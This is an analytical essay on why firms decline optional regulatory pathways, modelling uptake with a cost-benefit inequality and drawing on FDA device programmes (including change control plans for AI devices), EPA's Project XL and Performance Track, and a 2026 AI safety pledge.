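# Why Developers Ignore Optional Regulatory Pathways, and What That Predicts for AI Safety Frameworks

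## What an optional pathway is and how a firm decides whether to use it

An optional pathway is a route, programme or commitment that a public authority offers or endorses and that a firm may decline without breaking the law. A medical device maker may choose a newer form of review over the standard one, a factory may promise to pollute less than its permit allows, and a technology company may sign a safety pledge. A firm that declines takes the default route, which is either the existing approval process or no process at all. Inaraja Vera, in *Voluntary Regulation*, describes the general approach as guiding firms by persuasion rather than by mandates. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, estimate that the United States has perhaps 200 voluntary environmental programmes and the European Union more than 300, and they find that most attract only a small percentage of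 eligible firms.

Low use is harder to understand when the authority built the pathway to save firms trouble. In 2002 Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let medical device makers hire accredited outside organisations to inspect their factories in place of the agency's own staff. Makers that sell abroad had faced a separate inspection for each country's authority. An outside inspector could cover several authorities in one visit, on a date agreed months ahead, whereas the FDA usually gave about a week's notice. Yet *Medical Devices* (2007), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that outside organisations carried out only two inspections on their own between March 2004 and October 2006. GAO's follow-up testimony, *Medical Devices* (2008), reports that the total had reached five by January 2008.

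The default route explains much of this. The FDA's own inspections were free, and the agency was behind schedule. The law required a visit every two years to domestic makers of medium- and high-risk devices, but five or six years sometimes passed between visits. A maker that took up the offer would pay for an inspection it might otherwise not have faced for years, and that inspection could lead to regulatory action. One industry representative asked GAO why a manufacturer would request and pay for something that could lead the FDA to close it down. GAO interviewed only 13 companies and organisations outside the FDA, and did not choose them as a representative sample, so these reasons are plausible but have not been measured.

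### Four kinds of pathway

Some optional pathways are alternative procedures inside a mandatory regime. The firm needs approval either way and chooses how to get it. For example, under a 2022 law, device makers "may submit" a plan of future changes to a product, according to FDA slides. If the plan is approved, they can make those changes without a supplemental application. Other pathways are recognition programmes, which reward firms for going beyond the law. A firm's default is to obey the law and do no more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a recognition programme called Performance Track, which gave publicity and modest regulatory relief to facilities that made several commitments to go beyond legal requirements.

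Where the law sets a duty but leaves the method open, an authority may announce a recognised way to show compliance. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) describes a version of this for medical devices, in which a maker can support its application either with tests against technical standards that the FDA recognises (now nearly 1,500) or by other means. A public pledge has no approval process behind it. Six technology companies signed a pledge on controls and audits for artificial intelligence at the White House in September 2026.

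Some programmes fit more than one category. The EPA's 33/50 programme of the 1990s, in which companies promised to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, was a pledge that also brought public recognition. Coglianese and Nash sort programmes by who writes the terms: the government alone, government and firms in negotiation, or industry alone. The default route is a better guide to whether a firm will join, because the firm compares the offer with what happens if it does nothing.

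### The decision as an inequality

A simple model of that comparison has five terms. The firm joins if

s × B − T − D − L > 0

where every term measures a difference from the default route.

B is the benefit, which may be faster approval, fewer inspections, public credit, or a safe harbour, a legal protection such as reduced penalties or liability for firms that meet stated conditions. Any extra running cost of meeting the pathway's demands is subtracted from B. This matters for programmes with depth, which is how much a programme makes participants do beyond what they would have done anyway. Firms may also expect benefits that the official terms don't mention. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that firms joined 33/50 partly because they expected lighter scrutiny from regulators. B can also include avoiding a worse rule. Regulatory threat is the chance, as firms see it, that refusing a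 voluntary scheme will bring a binding and costlier rule. A high threat usually makes joining more attractive, although Inaraja Vera notes that it can sometimes reduce enrolment.

The chance that the firm will receive the benefit is s. An FDA programme separate from the factory inspections shows how s can fall. Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since a 1997 law, makers of many simpler devices have been able to send the application to an accredited private reviewer, who passes a recommendation to the FDA. Makers use this route to save time, but they lose that benefit if FDA staff then repeat the work. Miller and colleagues report that use of the programme fell from 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020, and they name repeated reviews among several causes. The repetition was worst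 in 2021 and 2022, after this fall, so repeated reviews cannot account for the whole decline.

T is the entry cost: the staff time, legal work and negotiation needed to get into a pathway, before any cost of complying with it. This cost was once unusually high for the FDA's De Novo route, which Congress created in 1997 for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) explains that a maker first had to file a 510(k) application and have the FDA reject it. Requests stayed at ten a year or fewer until 2012, when Congress allowed direct applications, and exceeded 20 in every year from 2013 to 2022. Since 2017, about 97% of requests have been direct. The timing fits the idea that a lower entry cost led to more requests, though later FDA guidance and the growth of medical software probably helped too.

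Entry costs can also keep firms from using a cheaper option. California requires large emitters of greenhouse gases to surrender a permit for each ton they emit. From 2013 to 2020, it let them cover up to 8% of their emissions with offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. Offsets cost 17–19% less than permits, but *Transaction Costs of Emissions Offsets* (Robinson 2026) found that fewer than half of regulated firms used any in the first two compliance periods, and about 60% did in the third. Most firms that bought offsets bought the maximum, which suggests a fixed cost of getting started rather than a cost per offset. Robinson's median estimate of that fixed cost is $37,000 to $56,000 per compliance period of two to three years. A fixed cost matters most to firms with little to save, and larger emitters did use offsets more often than smaller ones in the same sector.

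D is the disclosure risk, the expected loss from the chance that information a firm gives a regulator will reach enforcers, litigants, rivals or the public. This risk was clear in the factory inspection programme because the outside inspector's report went to the FDA, which made the final finding on compliance. L is lock-in, the future freedom a firm gives up by joining, including through terms that the authority can later tighten. For instance, a firm that accepts a cap on its factory's emissions may regret it when demand grows.

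The firm bears T, D and L whether or not the benefit arrives, so s multiplies only B. Suppose a company is considering a new approval procedure that would be worth $1.0m to it. Entry would cost $0.4m, and the company puts the cost of the disclosure risk at $0.1m and of the lock-in at $0.2m.

| Case (amounts in $m) | B | s | s × B | T | D | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New procedure, doubtful delivery | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
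| New procedure, better delivery | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| Public pledge | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |

The company declines if the chance of delivery is 60%, even though the benefit is two and a half times the entry cost. It joins if the chance is 80%. The break-even point is 70%, the sum of the three costs divided by the benefit. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 has the same effect as halving the entry cost, so a regulator may attract more applicants by delivering the promised benefit more reliably than by shortening its forms.

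The last row shows why many firms join pledges. The benefit is a twentieth as large and no more certain, but signing costs almost nothing, so the result is positive. Over 1,200 firms joined the EPA's 33/50 programme, and Coglianese and Nash cite a 1996 review that attributed the high participation to the ease of joining. The EPA tried to continue the programme with additional eligibility criteria but failed.

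### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

Doubt about a new pathway lowers s, and with it the expected benefit of joining. It also raises the value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by letting others go first and deciding once the pathway's real terms are known. Suppose the invented company thinks s is equally likely to be 1.0 or 0.6. Joining today is still worth $0.1m, based on the average of 0.8. If the company instead waits a year to see how its rivals fare, it can join if s is 1.0, gaining $0.3m, and stay out if s is 0.6. Waiting is therefore worth $0.15m on average, minus the cost of a year's delay. The company should wait unless that delay costs more than $0.05m, even though joining now would be profitable.

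Firms do seem to reason this way. Some of GAO's interviewees suggested that manufacturers were putting off a decision until they knew whether one inspection could satisfy several authorities and how the FDA would treat the reports. In *Next 510(k) Third Party Review*, a 2024 Medtech Insight article on the FDA's update plans for devices, the lawyer Joshua Oyster distinguished early adopters from followers who wanted to see whether the plans would save time. If every firm waits, none of them will produce the evidence the others need to decide.

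Going first can also put a company at a disadvantage. A company that takes a new kind of device through the De Novo route pays for the evidence, and competitors may then use the cheaper 510(k) process by pointing to its product. Aboy and colleagues think this could discourage applications, but they also describe the opposite case, in which a first mover with good data can make entry harder for competitors. Apple supported its heart-rhythm app with a clinical study of 602 people, and the FDA's resulting rules require clinical testing from later entrants as well.

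### How to read an uptake rate

An uptake rate is the number of users of a pathway divided by the number of firms, or products, that could have used it. The numerator is usually easy to find. For the factory inspections it was two, but the rate depends on the denominator. Over the same months the FDA inspected about 3,470 establishments at home and abroad, which would put uptake below 0.1%, but most of those inspections did not qualify for the programme. The FDA could tell GAO only that at most 277 might have qualified, because it did not routinely record which makers sold abroad. Dividing by 277 gives an uptake of about 0.7%, and the true figure may have been higher because 277 is a maximum. Even some eligible makers could not practically use the programme, since only 7 of the 16 accredited organisations had finished their training by October 2006.

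A well-used pathway can look neglected when it is compared with the wrong one. In recent years the De Novo route has been less than 1% the size of the 510(k) route but 76% the size of the route for high-risk devices. Aboy and colleagues call the comparison with 510(k) misleading, because a De Novo request creates a new category of device and every similar product afterwards goes through 510(k).

A firm can also be eligible for a pathway and have nothing to gain from it. Researchers can rarely measure the gain, but they can in the case of US corporate tax losses. Between 1998 and 2011, a company that made a loss could set it against past profits and receive an immediate refund, or save it to reduce future tax. The refund is usually worth more. On a $100 loss taxed at 35%, the company gets $35 now. If it instead uses the loss two years later, the tax saving has a present value of $30.60 at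 a 7% discount rate. *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) examined 1.2 million cases in which a firm was eligible for a refund and found that firms claimed it in only 37%.

Neither filing costs nor the value of waiting could explain this. Most firms that did not claim gained nothing by keeping the loss for later, and the largest firms claimed less often than somewhat smaller ones, which a fixed filing cost would not predict. The choice of accountant did matter for smaller firms, with certified public accountants 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim for their clients than preparers without a professional licence. Zwick points to the complexity of the tax code, which leaves some firms or their advisers confused about the choice or unaware of it, and creates interactions with other tax rules that can make a refund less attractive. The inequality applies only to firms that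 have noticed the offer and worked out whether to take it, and many firms have done neither.

For this reason, low uptake alone does not show why firms decline a pathway. Robinson's estimate for California has a similar limit. It measures how large a barrier would have to be to explain firms' choices, but that barrier could reflect staff time, fear that the regulator will cancel an offset, or worry about public image. The estimate therefore combines T with the inequality's other terms. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 5.4% of recently authorised AI medical devices had a pre-approved update plan, but the researchers concluded only that unidentified barriers remain.

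High uptake needs the same care, because it doesn't measure how much a programme changes what its members do. Coglianese and Nash cite research finding that members of 33/50 had made most of their reductions before the programme began. They also describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members because governments attach demanding entry conditions to valuable rewards.

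### Frontier AI developers and safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with building weapons, and what it will do at given risk levels. Where no law requires such a policy, the default route is no process. The White House pledge of September 2026, which these five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories promised internal controls, an independent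 external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves room for turning the steps into law over time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Signing therefore demanded little of the companies, but the eventual disclosure risk and lock-in depend on terms that nobody had yet settled.

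## Pre-approved update plans for AI medical devices in the United States

The FDA reviews a medical device at one point in time, using evidence about the version the maker submits. Makers of AI software, however, can keep improving it by training it on new data. They may also need to, because an AI model that reads scans can become less accurate when hospitals change their equipment or start to see different patients. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after approval, explains that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this kind of decline, because makers do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. Makers generally lock the model when the device is authorised, so it does not learn from the patients it is used on.

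A maker can still release a new version of a locked model. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must by default submit a new application to the FDA. For smaller changes, it usually only has to document the change. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined the 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found a median review time of 151 days for those reviewed through the 510(k) process. A company that wants to retrain its model every year could therefore spend months of each year waiting for permission.

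The FDA's remedy is the optional plan of future changes described in the previous section, formally called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device application, and the FDA reviews them together, so the planned changes don't need separate applications later.

### What a plan contains and what it permits

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it and how often updates are expected. It also states whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same on every device. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

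For each change, the modification protocol explains how the maker will collect and handle data, retrain the model, test the new version, and deliver the update to users. The maker must set the pass marks for the tests in advance. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks, comparing each modified version with the original device and considering the combined effect of all the changes.

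The guidance gives a hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. The system's update plan allows the maker to retrain the model to speed up detection, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes processing 20% faster and accuracy stays above that level, so the maker can release the new version immediately. The maker also wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, but must file a new application because the plan does not mention that change.

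Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, is a real case that followed much the same course. The FDA authorised it together with a plan for updates. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The maker also had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and to show that the update did not perform worse for particular groups of patients.

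The FDA names three types of change that may suit a plan: improvements in measured performance, new inputs or compatible equipment, and use in a specific group within the population that the device already serves. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. Reviewers must be satisfied with every change in a plan before they authorise it. If they still have objections at the end of the review, the maker can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may then authorise the device without it.

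In terms of the previous section's inequality, a plan involves little lock-in. The maker may leave a planned change undone or file an ordinary application for it instead. But if the company makes a planned change without following the protocol, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it or go to court to stop its sale. The disclosure risk also looks modest. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and the tests, which could give rivals some idea of a company's intentions, but makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries.

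### From proposal to final guidance

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress wrote them into law on December 29, 2022, for all devices, not only those with AI. The FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance on December 4, 2024. It reissued the final version in August 2025, on the 18th according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the page for the reissued version, describes the same three parts.

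Makers could submit a plan for any device without waiting for any of this guidance, because the 2022 law took effect without further rules, an official explained in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for industry. Another official called the plan "a fully optional mechanism".

### How many makers have used them

The 5.4% uptake rate in the previous section comes from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum (2026). Eglovitch reports that the researchers searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of 794. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

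The researchers also checked which parts of each plan were public. A list of changes was available for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Among the plans with a notification scheme, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly. These figures cover only public information, so a plan with no public impact assessment may still have contained one when the FDA reviewed it.

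Two other counts give higher rates for single years. The study of devices authorised in 2024 found plans in 28 of 168 (17%). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers with FDA applications, counted 30 plans among 295 devices (10%) cleared from January to November 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025).

| Count | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Uptake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
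| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | January–November 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10.2% |

The two single-year counts add up to 58 plans, which is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Different methods may explain some of the gap. The 2024 study took its data by hand from the FDA's summary of each device, whereas Innolitics used AI to identify devices and warns that it may have missed some. The FDA's records are also inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match the device's summary, so a search of the database alone could miss some plans. Even by the two higher counts, only about one device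 in eight had a plan.

The trend is unclear for the same reason. The single-year counts suggest that the number of plans barely rose between 2024 and 2025 while the number of devices grew quickly. But in the radiology review, 22 of the 34 devices with plans received clearance in 2025. *PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Jessica Paulsen, a senior FDA digital health official, also described a growing number of applications with plans.

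### Testing the explanations

Dabek and colleagues called low use of the plans a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices, but they did not identify its causes because their study counted plans and did not ask device makers why they had none. The explanations below therefore rest on other counts and on the views of a few lawyers, officials and company staff.

Many makers may have had nothing to put in a plan. A plan is useful only if the maker expects a change that would otherwise need a new application, and nobody has counted how many of the 794 devices met that condition. If 30% did (about 238 devices), and all 43 plans belonged to this group, uptake within it would be 18%. If only 10% did, uptake would be 54%, and the pathway would look popular. The overall rate of 5.4% is consistent with both cases.

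510(k) applications give some evidence of how often makers need permission for changes. In 2024, 20 of the 159 AI devices that went through the 510(k) process (about 13%) used the "special" version, which is for changes to a maker's own product. The true share of applications prompted by changes is probably higher, because makers can also use the traditional version for them. But makers may have been unable to foresee some of those changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European plans to adopt the same tool, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they first apply. Makers can also misjudge which changes qualify. Paulsen said that companies still propose plans for changes that do not need an application.

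A second possibility is that the final guidance came too late. It appeared 23 months into the three-year period that Dabek and colleagues studied. Makers that waited for it would then have had to write a plan and go through a review of several months, so few of their plans could have appeared before the middle of 2025. The rise in radiology fits this explanation. But an FDA official told the 2025 webinar that the final policy was "substantially similar" to the 2023 draft, so makers had known the main terms for well over a year. The near-flat total for 2025, though a rough count, also does not suggest that many makers had been waiting for the final version.

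People in the industry provide more direct evidence of the initial burden. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's summary of a conference session, warns that plans take more work at the start than ordinary applications and that staff may have to win over senior leadership. At the panel Al-Faruque covered, Yarmela Pavlovic, chief regulatory officer at the device maker Medtronic, said that a plan "doesn't reduce the work that needs to be done" but shifts it to a different time. The maker still has to retrain and test each new version, but it avoids the later application and the wait for an answer.

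Seeking approval for a plan may delay the product's launch. The FDA encourages makers to discuss a proposed plan with its staff before they apply. In Medtech Insight, the lawyer Joshua Oyster asked whether a plan saves any time if it requires an extra meeting first. Nate Brown, a lawyer on the same panel as Pavlovic, said that an ambitious plan might need two rounds of such meetings, and that the company would have to decide whether to hold back its main application in the meantime. Delaying the launch postpones all of the product's sales, while the plan helps only later, and only if the company makes the planned changes.

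Suppose each application for an update costs a maker $200,000 in paperwork and delayed sales, and including a plan adds $150,000 to the cost of the first application. If the maker expects to make one update, with a 50% chance that the plan will cover it, the plan would save $100,000 on average, which is less than it costs. With three such updates, the average saving rises to $300,000 and the plan is worthwhile. Plans should therefore appeal to companies that make regular, predictable updates, even if the initial cost is high, but not to companies that are unsure what their next version will look like.

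Lack of experience seems a weaker explanation. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the process was generally accessible. This is evidence against the idea that only large regulatory departments can manage it. However, the study covered only makers that had obtained plans, not those that considered one and gave up. Most makers are also new to the process or use it rarely. Of the 221 companies with an AI device cleared in 2025, 183 had only one, so they could not spread the effort of learning to write a plan over several products that year.

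The study also broke down the 2024 figures by country and medical field. American companies had plans for 17 of their 71 devices (24%), compared with 11 of 97 (11%) for foreign companies. One possible reason is that an FDA-approved plan removes the need for a new application only in the United States. A foreign company that also sells at home may still need a new review there before releasing the update, and it may not want to maintain two versions. Foreign companies may also find it harder to arrange early meetings with the FDA. The data are not enough to tell these reasons apart.

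Uptake also differed by field. Radiology had the most plans, but only 15 of its 125 devices (12%) had one, compared with 13 of 43 devices (30%) in all other fields together. Radiology devices also had shorter reviews than devices in other fields, with a median of 146 days. The model would predict this pattern, since a plan saves less time when the default route is faster. The numbers are small, though, and radiology devices may differ in other ways, such as how often their makers retrain them.

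Some companies probably hold back because they are waiting for others to go first. Oyster thought that a few visible successes could lead more and more companies to want plans, as they saw competitors with them. Large companies such as Medtronic, Abbott and Apple had obtained plans by October 2024. But a company that waits can learn from these examples only if it can see what the FDA accepted, and Oyster complained that the public details were limited. The later radiology review supports this complaint. It scored each plan's public documents for completeness, and the scores ranged from zero to the maximum of eight, with an average of five. Fuller summaries would help hesitant companies judge whether a plan is worthwhile, and would take the FDA little effort.

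Oyster also worried about the advice to include only a "limited number" of changes. The FDA did not define the limit, and Oyster thought it might vary between reviewers. This uncertainty lowers s, the chance of receiving the benefit. A company might spend months on a plan with six changes and then have to cut most of them to satisfy its reviewer.

A petition asked the FDA to exempt computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on radiology scans, from 510(k) review. An exemption would have removed the need for the applications that a plan is meant to avoid, so some makers may have held out for it instead of seeking a plan. The FDA refused, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets the refusal as confirmation that the agency prefers plans. If some makers were holding out, more of them may now seek plans.

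### Comparisons with other voluntary schemes in medicine

Makers of laboratory tests for antibiotic resistance have used a similar tool more readily. These tests use a threshold called a breakpoint to show whether a drug will work against a patient's infection. When the FDA recognises a new breakpoint, makers need to update their labels. According to FDA slides, the agency had cleared more than 60 of these tests with an agreed protocol for such updates before it issued guidance in 2023. FDA's *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test (AST) System Devices* (2023) then set out how makers of new tests could use a predetermined change control plan for the same purpose.

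Some of these products contain no software. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes one, a small antibiotic disc that the Italian company Liofilchem submitted with a plan for future breakpoint changes. 510k Database's *PCCP*, a page on a commercial website, lists 37 plans in microbiology and 32 in radiology, but its totals are inconsistent, so these counts are approximate. It also attributes the microbiology plans to AI, which cannot be true of the disc.

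Without a count of eligible tests, nobody can calculate an uptake rate to compare with the 5.4% for AI devices. But the tests have three features that AI devices often lack. The maker knows what kind of change is coming, the FDA decides when it is due, and the same short protocol can serve for many products. A plan is therefore likely to take little work to prepare and likely to be used. This suggests that makers have no general objection to advance approval, and that the difficulty with AI devices lies more in predicting the changes and describing them in enough detail.

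Two schemes for medicines have also had few users, but the reason is less clear. Since 2018 the FDA has offered drug developers pairs of meetings on model-informed drug development, the use of mathematical models to choose doses or design trials. The European Medicines Agency's OPEN scheme, which began in December 2020, lets regulators from outside the European Union take part in the agency's reviews of medicines. The FDA accepted only a few meeting requests each quarter, and OPEN at first covered only COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, so low use may reflect a shortage of places or eligible products as much as reluctance among companies.

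## Two American environmental programmes: Project XL and Performance Track

In November 1995 the EPA offered factories much broader relief than an update plan, which spares a device maker one kind of application. Under Project XL, short for "excellence and leadership", a company could ask the agency to waive almost any environmental rule at a plant if the company's own plan for the site would give better environmental results. President Clinton called the programme a "regulatory blueprint for the future".

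The possible gains were large. Air pollution rules could require a plant to get a new permit each time it changed its production process, a heavy burden in industries where processes change constantly. Blackman and Boyd (1999), in *Tailored Regulation*, report that four of the first eight projects replaced such rules with a single limit on the whole plant's emissions. The plant could then reorganise production freely as long as it stayed under the limit. A pulp mill that accepted plantwide limits on air, water and hazardous waste emissions reported savings of $376,000 in the first year and expected more than $10 million over 15 years.

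Few companies took up the offer. In December 1999, 15 projects were under way, and about 50 organisations were taking part by 2003, when the EPA stopped receiving proposals. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) describes participation as considerably lower than anticipated at the launch.

### From proposal to signed agreement

A company began by sending the EPA a proposal. A team from the agency's headquarters and regional offices judged it against criteria that included better environmental performance, lower costs, measurable objectives and the involvement of people outside the company. If the proposal passed, the company, the regulators and local community groups negotiated a final project agreement. The EPA could still reject the agreement after everyone else had accepted it. If the agency approved it, it had to publish a draft regulation for that one site for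 public comment before issuing the final version.

Negotiations often took thousands of hours. The chipmaker Intel needed 100 meetings of four to six hours each to settle its agreement. Companies spent more than 20 months negotiating on average, according to Coglianese and Nash's 2016 review of voluntary programmes. Such a delay was probably most damaging to companies whose reason for wanting an agreement was that their production changed quickly.

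Much of the argument was about what counted as "superior" performance, which the EPA had left undefined to encourage creative proposals. Steinzor (1996), in *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL*, pointed out that a company could measure improvement against its actual emissions, the amount its permit allowed, or the amount it expected to emit after an expansion. Suppose a plant emits 60 tons of a pollutant a year, has a permit for 100 and expects to emit 130 once it expands. A promise to emit no more than 90 tons would improve on both the permit and the forecast, but it would let actual emissions rise by half.

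Because there was no definition, companies asked for many exemptions. The draft agreement for a Georgia mill owned by the paper company Weyerhaeuser listed ten pages of them, though some may have been dropped before final approval. EPA regional staff replied to the draft that they were not comfortable that they could explain the net benefit to the environment. Steinzor, a critic who wanted stricter conditions, also blamed the way the EPA had organised the programme. The policy office in charge had no regulatory authority, so it needed the agreement of the EPA's specialist staff and of state regulators.

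### What an agreement cost

For *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations*, Blackman and Mazurek (1999) conducted a telephone survey in autumn 1998 of representatives of the plants and EPA regional offices involved in 11 projects. They asked what each agreement had cost to develop, how that cost was divided among six stages of the process, and which issues had mattered most. They reported an average cost of over $450,000 per firm.

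Blackman and Boyd cite the same research but give a figure of about $325,000 per firm. The final report to the EPA, which funded the work, probably explains the difference. In that report, *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues put the average at $350,000 for the plant and $110,000 for the EPA regional office, or $460,000 per project. The higher figure therefore appears to include the regulator's costs, even though the 1999 paper calls it a cost per firm. The lower figure appears to cover only the company's share, and it excludes new pollution control equipment. The remaining $25,000 gap may come from revisions made before the survey appeared in a journal in 2001, since the published *Tailored regulation* cites that version.

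Joining therefore cost a company roughly $325,000 to $350,000. The total cost to everyone involved was higher than the survey's figure of $460,000, which did not include the time of EPA headquarters staff.

About half of the cost came from dealing with EPA regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Talks with community and environmental groups, which many critics had expected to be the most expensive part, accounted for about a fifth. Respondents most often chose the unclear guidelines on superior performance and poor coordination between EPA offices as the issues that had mattered most. Companies have a motive to blame the regulator, but EPA regional staff were among the respondents, and Steinzor had identified the same two problems while arguing for tougher rules.

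The most innovative proposals, which Project XL was meant to encourage, cost the most. Krupnick and colleagues compared the cost of each project with 23 characteristics of the plant and its proposal, and found that the complexity of the proposal explained the differences in cost. Every project above the median cost of $540,000 either covered more than one plant or asked to replace repeated air permits with an overall limit. None of the cheaper projects asked for such a limit, and only one covered more than one plant. With 23 characteristics and 11 projects, some correlations would appear by chance, but this one is strong and has a plausible cause, because a broader waiver affects more rules and needs the consent of more officials.

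Nearly all the companies in the survey were large, as one would expect with such a high fixed cost. But the researchers surveyed only participants in the negotiations, so they could not estimate how many smaller companies the cost had kept away.

Entry cost does not fully explain the low numbers. The pulp mill's first-year savings would have covered the average company's cost of getting an agreement. But a company had to spend the money before it knew whether the EPA would approve, so the chance of receiving the benefit (s in the inequality) also mattered. Krupnick and colleagues also mention doubts about whether the programme had a sound legal basis, and Steinzor quotes the EPA staff motto "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL."

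Companies also had a reason to let others go first, as makers of new medical devices do under the De Novo route. The EPA mainly aimed to spread successful ideas to plants that had not taken part. Using an economic model, Blackman and Boyd found that if rivals can copy an agreement for free, the regulator may be unable to attract any companies, however generous its offer.

### Performance Track asked for less

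The EPA's next major programme, Performance Track, grew out of StarTrack, a small New England programme that required annual audits and a periodic check by an outside auditor. The regional office wrote to 1,300 potential members, but only 15 facilities were taking part by 1999. Their managers complained about the cost and said the EPA had not delivered the promised benefits. When the agency launched Performance Track nationally in 2000, it wanted a simpler design that would cost applicants less.

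To join Performance Track, a facility needed an environmental management system (a set of internal procedures for setting environmental goals and checking progress). It also needed a good recent record of obeying the law, evidence of past improvements, and a plan for keeping its neighbours informed. It had to make commitments, usually four, to go beyond legal requirements. The facility chose its own goals, and the EPA did not define how ambitious they had to be. The application form was 29 pages long. The agency helped applicants correct mistakes, did not visit sites before admitting them, and accepted 783 of 1,044 applications (75%).

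Performance Track members received publicity, a flag to fly outside the plant and access to senior officials. The EPA also made them a low priority for routine inspections, let some of them store hazardous waste for longer, and reduced some of their paperwork. In 2004 the EPA estimated that these regulatory benefits would save members a total of $700,000 over three years. Coglianese and Nash put the saving at about $1,350 a year for each member, but they count 298 members in 2004, which would make it less than $800. In a 2006 survey, members ranked the regulatory benefits last among 12 possible reasons for joining.

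Performance Track admitted 227 facilities in its first round and had 547 members when it closed. About 700,000 facilities in the United States held environmental permits, so uptake was below 0.1%. That comparison group is probably too broad, because many permit holders would have had to create a management system first. About 5,460 facilities already had one certified under ISO 14001, an international standard that closely resembles the EPA's requirement. Even if every member had come from this smaller group, only about one in ten of its facilities would have joined.

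The number of separate decisions to join was even smaller, because five organisations accounted for 142 of the final 547 members. Those 142 included 36 facilities of the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson and 37 post offices.

### Who joined, and whether they performed better

Coglianese and Nash studied the choice to join in two ways. They first paired five member plants with five similar plants that had never applied, matching them by industry, size, compliance record and surrounding community, and interviewed the environmental managers. Managers at member plants said that their superiors supported the idea and that joining was easy because they already met most of the requirements. The other plants also appeared to be eligible, but their managers saw little interest from their superiors, and one said, "You just can't do everything."

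The researchers then surveyed a larger group and received 678 replies. Applicants and non-applicants rated exemption from inspections almost equally important (3.23 and 3.22 on average). Applicants cared more about recognition as a top performer (4.19 against 3.58) and worried less about every drawback in the survey. The largest difference was in the fear that the government would scrutinise participants more closely, which non-applicants rated at 3.24 and applicants at 2.55. The programme promised fewer inspections, but many facilities apparently did not expect closer contact with the regulator to reduce their burden.

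These answers should be treated with caution because only about a third of the applicants and a fifth of the other facilities that received the survey replied, and applicants may have become less worried after they joined. Still, both studies suggest that members, whom Coglianese and Nash call "extroverts", stood out for their interest in dealing with the government and the public.

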